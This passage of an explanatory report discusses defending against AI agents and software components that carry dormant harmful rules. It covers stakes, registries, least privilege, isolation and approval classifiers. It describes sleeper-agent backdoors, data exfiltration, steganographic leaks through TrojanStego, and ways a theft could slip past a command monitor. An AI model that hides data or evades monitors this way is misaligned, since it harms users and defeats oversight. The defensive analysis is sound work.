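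Google has compared its identity check for app developers to showing identification at an airport, which is separate from the search of the bags. The check does not examine what an app does. It is meant to stop people from returning under a new name after Google has removed their malware, and the repeat offenders in Hsu and colleagues' data suggest that this is a real problem.

F-Droid, a volunteer catalogue of open-source Android apps, says the registration rule could end its project, because it can't make independent developers register and has no right to register their apps as its own. Digital-rights groups add that some developers need anonymity, particularly under repressive governments, and that Google would decide what people may install even from outside its own store. Google has since offered limited accounts for students and hobbyists, and a slower way to install unverified apps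 that includes a one-day wait. The wait is meant to stop scammers who talk victims through an installation over the phone.

Identity checks make it harder to start over under a new identity, but how much harder depends on what a false or borrowed identity costs. They can't help when a thief takes over a real person's account. This happened in the axios attack, where the maintainer was already known by name, and Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) draws the same lesson from it.

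### Liability, escrow and insurance

A verified name gives victims someone to sue. Whether that deters a publisher depends on its chance of losing in court and how much it can pay. Suppose a publisher can make $800,000 by stealing calendar data and has a 10% chance of losing in court. The damages would have to exceed $8 million to make the theft unprofitable. A publisher with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $10,000.

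Holding a publisher accountable also requires a law that covers the harm. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can hold its maker responsible for defects introduced by its updates. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects most volunteers from liability but leaves their users without this remedy. It covers the destruction or corruption of personal data, but the assistant only copies calendars. The assistant's victims would probably have to trace the theft to it and then rely on data-protection law.

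*Escrow* avoids the courts by having a neutral party hold a payment until the buyer gets what they paid for. Gatta and colleagues describe a version for AI agents called ERC-8183, in which a client deposits the fee in advance, the agent does the job, and an evaluator orders the fee released or refunded. This works well against an agent that takes the money and does nothing. But if the calendar assistant schedules the meetings and also copies the calendar, the evaluator will see a finished job and release the fee. Even a refund would cost the publisher only the fee, which may be much less than the data is worth.

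If a publisher has no money, insurance can still compensate its victims, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to inspect the product. But liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured, so they may cover harm from a rule hidden by a contractor but not from one hidden by the publisher. Insurers also set premiums largely from past claims, and a dormant component has none. Finally, insurers rely on most customers not claiming at once, while a trigger set for 1 March could produce a million claims that day.

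### How large a stake must be

A *stake* is money that a publisher deposits and loses if misconduct is established. Unlike damages, it is already in somebody else's hands when the harm occurs. Gatta and colleagues add a stake to their model of the choice between honest work and defection. Let *S* be the stake for each dollar of business that customers entrust to the publisher, and let *a* be the cost of tying up each staked dollar for one period. With κ again as the cost of restarting, and ignoring the cost of good service, the immediate payoffs are

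$$
\text{honest} = f\,v - a\,S\,v, \qquad \text{defect} = (\theta - S)\,v - \kappa
$$

Defection brings no immediate advantage, even at the largest volume *v*(1,1) that a perfect and mature reputation attracts, once the stake reaches

$$
\bar S = \frac{\theta - f - \kappa / v(1,1)}{1-a}
$$

With the earlier figures (θ = 0.8, *f* = 0.05, κ = 0.1 and *v* = 1) and *a* = 0.02, the required stake is 0.65/0.98, or about 66%. A publisher that handles $1 million of its customers' value would have to deposit about $663,000. Tying up that money would cost an honest publisher about $13,000 a period, more than a quarter of its $50,000 in fees. The publisher of a free extension would need a stake of 71% and would have no fees to fund it.

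Gatta and colleagues call this threshold myopic because it ignores later income. If defection also ends the publisher's business, a smaller stake may be enough. In the earlier example, with a fee of 0.03, even a permanent ban did not deter theft. Combining the ban with a stake *S* makes honesty worth 0.6 − 0.4*S* and defection worth 0.7 − *S*, so any stake above about 17% is enough.

All these figures hold only if somebody always proves the theft. If the publisher loses its stake only with probability *d*, the denominator of the threshold becomes *d* − *a*.

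| Chance that misconduct is proved | Stake needed, as a share of the value handled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 66% |
| 50% | 135% |
| 10% | 813% |
| 2% or less | No stake is large enough |

In the last row, a larger stake costs an honest publisher at least as much as it costs a thief on average. Secretly copying calendars may well belong in that row.

A deposit also gives no protection if the publisher can withdraw it before the harmful behavior starts, for example on 28 February when the rule triggers on 1 March. The platform would have to hold the money for longer than it takes to discover the behavior, which was 17 months for ShadyPanda's extensions. Holding it longer raises the cost to every honest publisher.

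The threshold also counts only what a publisher can take from the business it handles. The competitor who bought the assistant to read an engineering firm's calendars would treat the deposit as part of the purchase price. A deposit can even give outsiders a reason to do harm. A rival who learned the phrase that activates a contractor's hidden rule could use it to make an innocent publisher lose its deposit.

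### Registries for AI agents

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for AI agents on the public blockchain Ethereum, combines some of these pieces. Gatta and colleagues describe its three registries. The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a token that serves as a lasting identifier. The token records which blockchain address controls the agent and links to a card listing what the agent can do and where to reach it. The *Reputation Registry* lets clients attach public feedback to that identity, and each marketplace can calculate its own score. The *Validation Registry* holds other evidence, such as a cryptographic proof or a statement from secure hardware about the environment where an agent runs.

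This design keeps an agent's feedback from being locked inside one company's store. A marketplace could also require stakes or escrow, since the standard leaves payments to other systems.

Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's protocol identity, which is the token, from its economic identity, which is the person or company that profits from the agent. ERC-8004 establishes only the protocol identity. Anyone can abandon a token with bad feedback and create another, or create many and use them to give one another good feedback. Owners can also transfer these tokens, and the feedback stays attached.

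The card can also point to an online service whose owner can replace the program behind it. If the calendar assistant had an entry, its publisher could sell the token in January and the buyer could install new code in February. The old feedback would still be there, and a client could miss the change unless it demanded fresh proof of which program was running.

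## Limiting the damage a trusted component can do

Scans, pinned versions and stakes all aim to lower the chance that the calendar assistant will harm its users. Another approach needs no verdict on the assistant. It assumes that any component may defect one day, and limits in advance what the component could take or destroy. As a rough guide,

$$
\text{expected loss} = P(\text{defection}) \times \text{value within reach}
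$$

Users can rarely measure the chance that a component will defect, but they have some control over how much damage it could do. The broadest Gmail permission that Google offers app developers lets an app read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a user's email. A read-only permission for Google Calendar lets an app see and download any calendar the user can open. Suppose that the assistant has a 1% chance of defecting, that losing control of the mailbox would cost its user $20,000, partly because a thief could use it to reset other passwords, and that a stolen calendar would cost $500.

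| Access | What the assistant could do if it defected | Value within reach | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mailbox | Read, send and permanently delete all mail | $20,000 | $200 |
| Read-only calendar | Copy every calendar the user can open | $500 | $5 |

The dollar figures are invented, but the ratio between them matters more. Getting from $200 to $5 by examining the assistant would require lowering the chance of defection from 1% to 0.025%. If a scanner were as accurate as Microsoft's was on Microsoft's own test models, a clean result would lower that chance only to about 0.12%.

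Read-only access wouldn't stop the assistant from stealing the calendar when its hidden rule triggers on 1 March, because copying a calendar requires only reading it. The assistant also has to send invitations, which requires more than read-only access.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also limits deliberate harm, since a program that can't open a mailbox can't steal from it, whatever its author intended.

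They also advised designers to refuse access unless a rule allows it. If someone forgets to permit a necessary action, the program stops working and users complain, but if someone forgets to forbid a dangerous one, everything keeps working and nobody notices.

An AI agent needs finer limits than a list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the tools an agent can see, the steps at which it may use them, the details it may fill in, the data it gets back, and the access it can pass on to other agents. The calendar assistant could have only a calendar tool, use it only after a request for a meeting, and invite only people the user has named. The tool could return free and busy times without event titles, which would keep the word "Kestrel" from reaching a rule triggered by it. A helper that fetches the holiday list would get no calendar access.

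Limiting a component's access means the user loses some features and has more decisions to make. An assistant with access only to free and busy times can't determine that a coffee is easier to move than a board meeting. Some of the decisions are easy, though. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes a consent screen where a user can give an app access to Calendar but not Gmail.

### Isolation from the network

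Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary term for the calendar problem is *confinement*, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data to anyone else. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a theft by an AI agent: access to a secret, an active trigger, the authority to act, a route out, and someone able to receive the result. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The route out is a good choice because a network administrator can block it without understanding the component.

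A firewall could let the assistant contact only its calendar server and the holiday website. Matsuoka also recommends that no single agent have both unrestricted access to private data and an unrestricted way to send it. One part of the assistant could read the calendar without a network connection, while another could fetch the holidays without access to the calendar.

Isolating an agent from the rest of the computer also helps. In the experiment with self-spreading instructions, confining each agent to a temporary workspace reduced complete infections to zero. Written warnings to the agent lowered the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. But none of the 82 public configurations the same researchers could read had this isolation switched on.

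The limits on a component have to be enforced from outside it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might also get past the limits. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets is even weaker.

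Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If the holiday website moved to a new address, the assistant would lose access to holiday data until someone updated the firewall.

A useful assistant also has to communicate, so it can still leak small amounts of data through its messages. Matsuoka cites an experiment called TrojanStego, in which altered models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text. A receiver who knew the code recovered 87% of them, and over 97% when the model produced three versions. Thirty-two bits hold about four characters, so a 16-character password would take at least four messages. That could be fast enough for stealing a password, though copying a calendar this way would be slow.

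### Approval by a separate mechanism

A bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys, held by different people. Saltzer and Schroeder call this *separation of privilege* and point out that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise what is protected. The assistant could likewise need a separate approval before it deletes a series of meetings or writes to someone outside the company.

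When an action needs a second approval, it usually comes from the user, and users get tired of checking requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions went on.

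The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own classifier. But its usage data support the same conclusion, since users approve 97% of permission requests. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. Some of those plans were probably just bad, but the difference suggests that asking people less often, about larger decisions, may work better.

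Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to fool it, and Anthropic had used some of the attacks in that set to improve it. The classifier can also block legitimate work, which the user then has to approve by hand or do another way.

### A monitor tested on one theft

Pallakonda and colleagues, who trained the credential-stealing agents, built a monitor of this kind that anyone running an agent can use. It checks each command before execution. A small classifier first reads only the command and labels it safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Critical commands then go to a judge, a language model that also reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

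They tested it on 10,007 commands, of which 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were thefts. The classifier alone caught every theft but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands. With the judge, the monitor still caught every theft and wrongly blocked 1.73% of the legitimate commands, or about 118. At that rate, an agent that issues 200 legitimate commands a day would have three or four blocked by mistake.

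The monitor added an average of 520 milliseconds per command. Nearly a third of the test commands were thefts, all of which went to the judge, so the delay in ordinary use should be shorter. If only the 16.35% of commands flagged by mistake went to the judge, the average would be about 200 milliseconds.

The false-alarm figure comes from thousands of different legitimate commands, but all 3,181 thefts behind the detection figure used the same command in different conversations. If they had been 3,181 independent examples of what thieves do, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below about 0.1%. Instead, they show that the monitor reliably recognises one command, which is why Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval for detection.

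The command was also fairly obvious, since it collected the computer's stored settings, which often include passwords, and uploaded them to an address containing "exfil", short for exfiltration. A smaller judge still let two of the thefts through, both in conversations where the user was already asking about credentials for the same storage service. A real attacker would probably choose a less revealing name. The calendar assistant could steal information even less conspicuously by adding one extra guest to each meeting, because that command would have the same form as any other invitation.

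### Why access should not grow with a good record

People tend to give a component more freedom the longer it behaves well. For example, they may stop checking an agent's commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its agent's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without the user's approval each time.

Suppose an app store adopted a public rule that gave the assistant full mailbox access after two clean years. If a dormant assistant would behave well until 1 March, the clean years don't change the 1% chance that this one is dormant. But full access raises the value within its reach from $500 to $20,500, and the expected loss from $5 to $205. A dishonest publisher would also know exactly how long to wait for what is, in Gatta and colleagues' terms, a larger prize for defection.

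*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's access to what its current task requires and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. Under that rule, the assistant would have access to mail only while a task required it, no matter how long the assistant had been in service.

A good record can still justify asking the user for fewer confirmations. If the assistant has moved thousands of meetings without a mistake, its user can reasonably stop confirming each move, because the record is good evidence that accidents are rare and the user can undo a bad move. Neither reason applies to giving the assistant access to the user's mailbox.

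### Backups the component cannot reach

A backup limits the damage from deletion only if the component can't delete the backup too. Matsuoka recommends separate credentials for backups, old versions that an agent can't alter or cause to expire, and at least one copy that is offline or under separate administration. A narrower permission can provide a little of the same protection. Gmail's broadest permission lets an app delete mail immediately and permanently, while the next one down lets it read, write and send mail but not bypass the trash.

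Backups require storage and some administration, and restoring one loses whatever work people did since the last copy. They don't help against theft, since restoring a calendar doesn't remove the thief's copy.

Matsuoka advises responders to begin by revoking the agents' credentials, cutting their outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only, all of which they can do before anyone has found the dormant rule. They should then rebuild the agents' memories from records of known origin, because restoring an old copy could bring the rule back.

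### A million copies at once

Calculating expected loss separately for each user hides the risk that a popular component will harm all its users at once. Suppose a million people each use a different calendar program, and each program independently has a 1% chance of defecting this year. About 10,000 people will be harmed, almost certainly between 9,500 and 10,500. If they all use the same program, with the same 1% chance, the expected number harmed is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all million are, perhaps at the same time.

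Matsuoka calls this correlated failure. A good rating makes it worse by putting identical copies on more machines. A company that could easily restore one employee's calendar may be unable to restore 5,000 in a day. If the assistant also runs on the machines that manage the backups, one trigger could disable both the calendars and the means of restoring them.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on. A company could follow this by giving half its staff a different assistant, though it would then have to support two products. The two assistants would also have to be built on different language models. If both publishers had downloaded the same model, a trigger in its weights could affect everyone.

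### Combinations that close every route

Matsuoka asks which controls would prevent the worst case, in which dormant agents across a large organisation destroy data that nobody can restore. He finds that this can happen only if six conditions all hold: an agent contains a harmful rule, the rule survives until needed, a trigger occurs, the agent has the authority to act, something valuable is within its reach, and containment and recovery fail.

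The harm must also reach many agents, by one of three routes. A harmful rule can arrive in a common release and wait for a trigger sent to every copy. Someone can plant the rule after release, for example in shared memory, and then send the trigger. Or infected agents can pass the infection to one another. Writing *C* for the six shared conditions together, the disaster requires

$$
C \land \big[(\text{release} \land \text{broadcast}) \lor (\text{planting} \land \text{broadcast}) \lor \text{spread}\big]
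$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The smallest sets of conditions that a defender can block to prevent it are these:

| What the defender blocks | Why no route remains |
|---|---|
| Any one of the six shared conditions | Every route needs all six |
| The broadcast trigger and spread between agents | The first two routes need a broadcast and the third needs spread |
| Harmful releases, later planting and spread between agents | Each block closes one route |

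Scanning releases closes only the first route, and filtering incoming messages does not stop agents from infecting one another. Matsuoka considers the first three shared conditions hard to rule out because defenders would have to prove that no agent contains a hidden rule or will ever meet its trigger. But defenders can control agents' authority, the targets they can reach, and recovery without knowing anything about the rule.

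The result is purely logical, so it assumes that each block works every time. A filter that stops 90% of triggers still leaves the route open. Blocking broadcasts does little against a rule that triggers on 1 March, since every copy has a clock. The sixth condition matters only because the disaster consists of lasting destruction; perfect backups would not stop the agents from copying the data.

### When infections feed one another

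Matsuoka also works through an example of the third route with two kinds of agent. Networked agents can write to shared storage and send messages. More isolated agents mostly work alone but read some of what the networked agents produce. Each entry below is the average number of new, lasting infections that one infected agent causes before someone removes it. The rows show which kind of agent is infected, networked first, and the columns show which kind it infects.

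$$
B_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
B_{\text{after}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & 0.08 \\ 0.10 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Before any controls are applied, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.092, which means infections grow by about 9% per round and 100 infections would become about 241 after ten rounds. They grow because networked and isolated agents infect each other. Within each group, an infected agent infects fewer than one other member on average, so someone who checked each group alone would expect the infection to die out.

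The second matrix represents the same agents with isolated messages, quarantined imports, start-up settings that agents can't change, and faster removal of infected agents. The growth factor falls to 0.381, and 100 infections would shrink to about six after three rounds. When both within-group numbers *a* and *d* are below one, and *b* and *c* are the cross-group numbers, the infection grows only if

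$$
bc > (1-a)(1-d)
$$

In the first matrix, that is 0.22 against 0.1375. Lowering the 0.40 to 0.24 would alone stop the growth, so defenders may achieve a lot by blocking one connection between groups.

Matsuoka invented all eight numbers to illustrate the feedback, so the fall from 1.092 to 0.381 doesn't measure how well these controls work in practice. The model also doesn't cover a million identical copies with the same date trigger, because those copies don't need to infect one another.

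### Components that need broad access

All these limits are easiest to apply to a component with a narrow job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why general-purpose agents are harder to limit. An ordinary program has a stated function, so someone can list the access it needs, but a language model can carry out so many functions that no short list fits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a common type of access token for code repositories that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open.

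One option is to let access change with the task. For example, the assistant could read mail only for the few minutes it takes to find a flight confirmation. But software can underestimate or overestimate the access a task needs, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request may cover more than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

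Restrictions can substantially reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, which completed 67% of a standard set of tasks with its security guarantee in place. Some of the remaining tasks might have failed even without restrictions. Such designs are a poor fit for agents that work by clicking around a screen, because these agents have no separate, well-defined tools to permit or refuse. Users can still give them a separate account or computer that holds only the files for the job.

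### Harm within the permissions

A component can do some harm using only the permissions its job requires. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when their trigger appeared. A coding agent must have permission to write code, and a permission system can't distinguish secure code from vulnerable code. In another experiment he cites, an altered shopping agent, which had permission to make purchases, bought the product its attacker had chosen.

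Even a model with no tools, passwords or network connection can give bad advice, and a person may act on it. The calendar assistant could suggest Thursday for a meeting about a bid that closes on Wednesday. No data would leave the company, the suggestion would need no unusual access, and restoring a backup would not recover the lost contract.

Protection against this kind of harm has to come from checking the work itself, through software tests, a colleague's review or a second source of advice. Each takes time that the component was supposed to save. A second language model can do some of the checking faster, but if it shares the component's weights, the same trigger may affect both.
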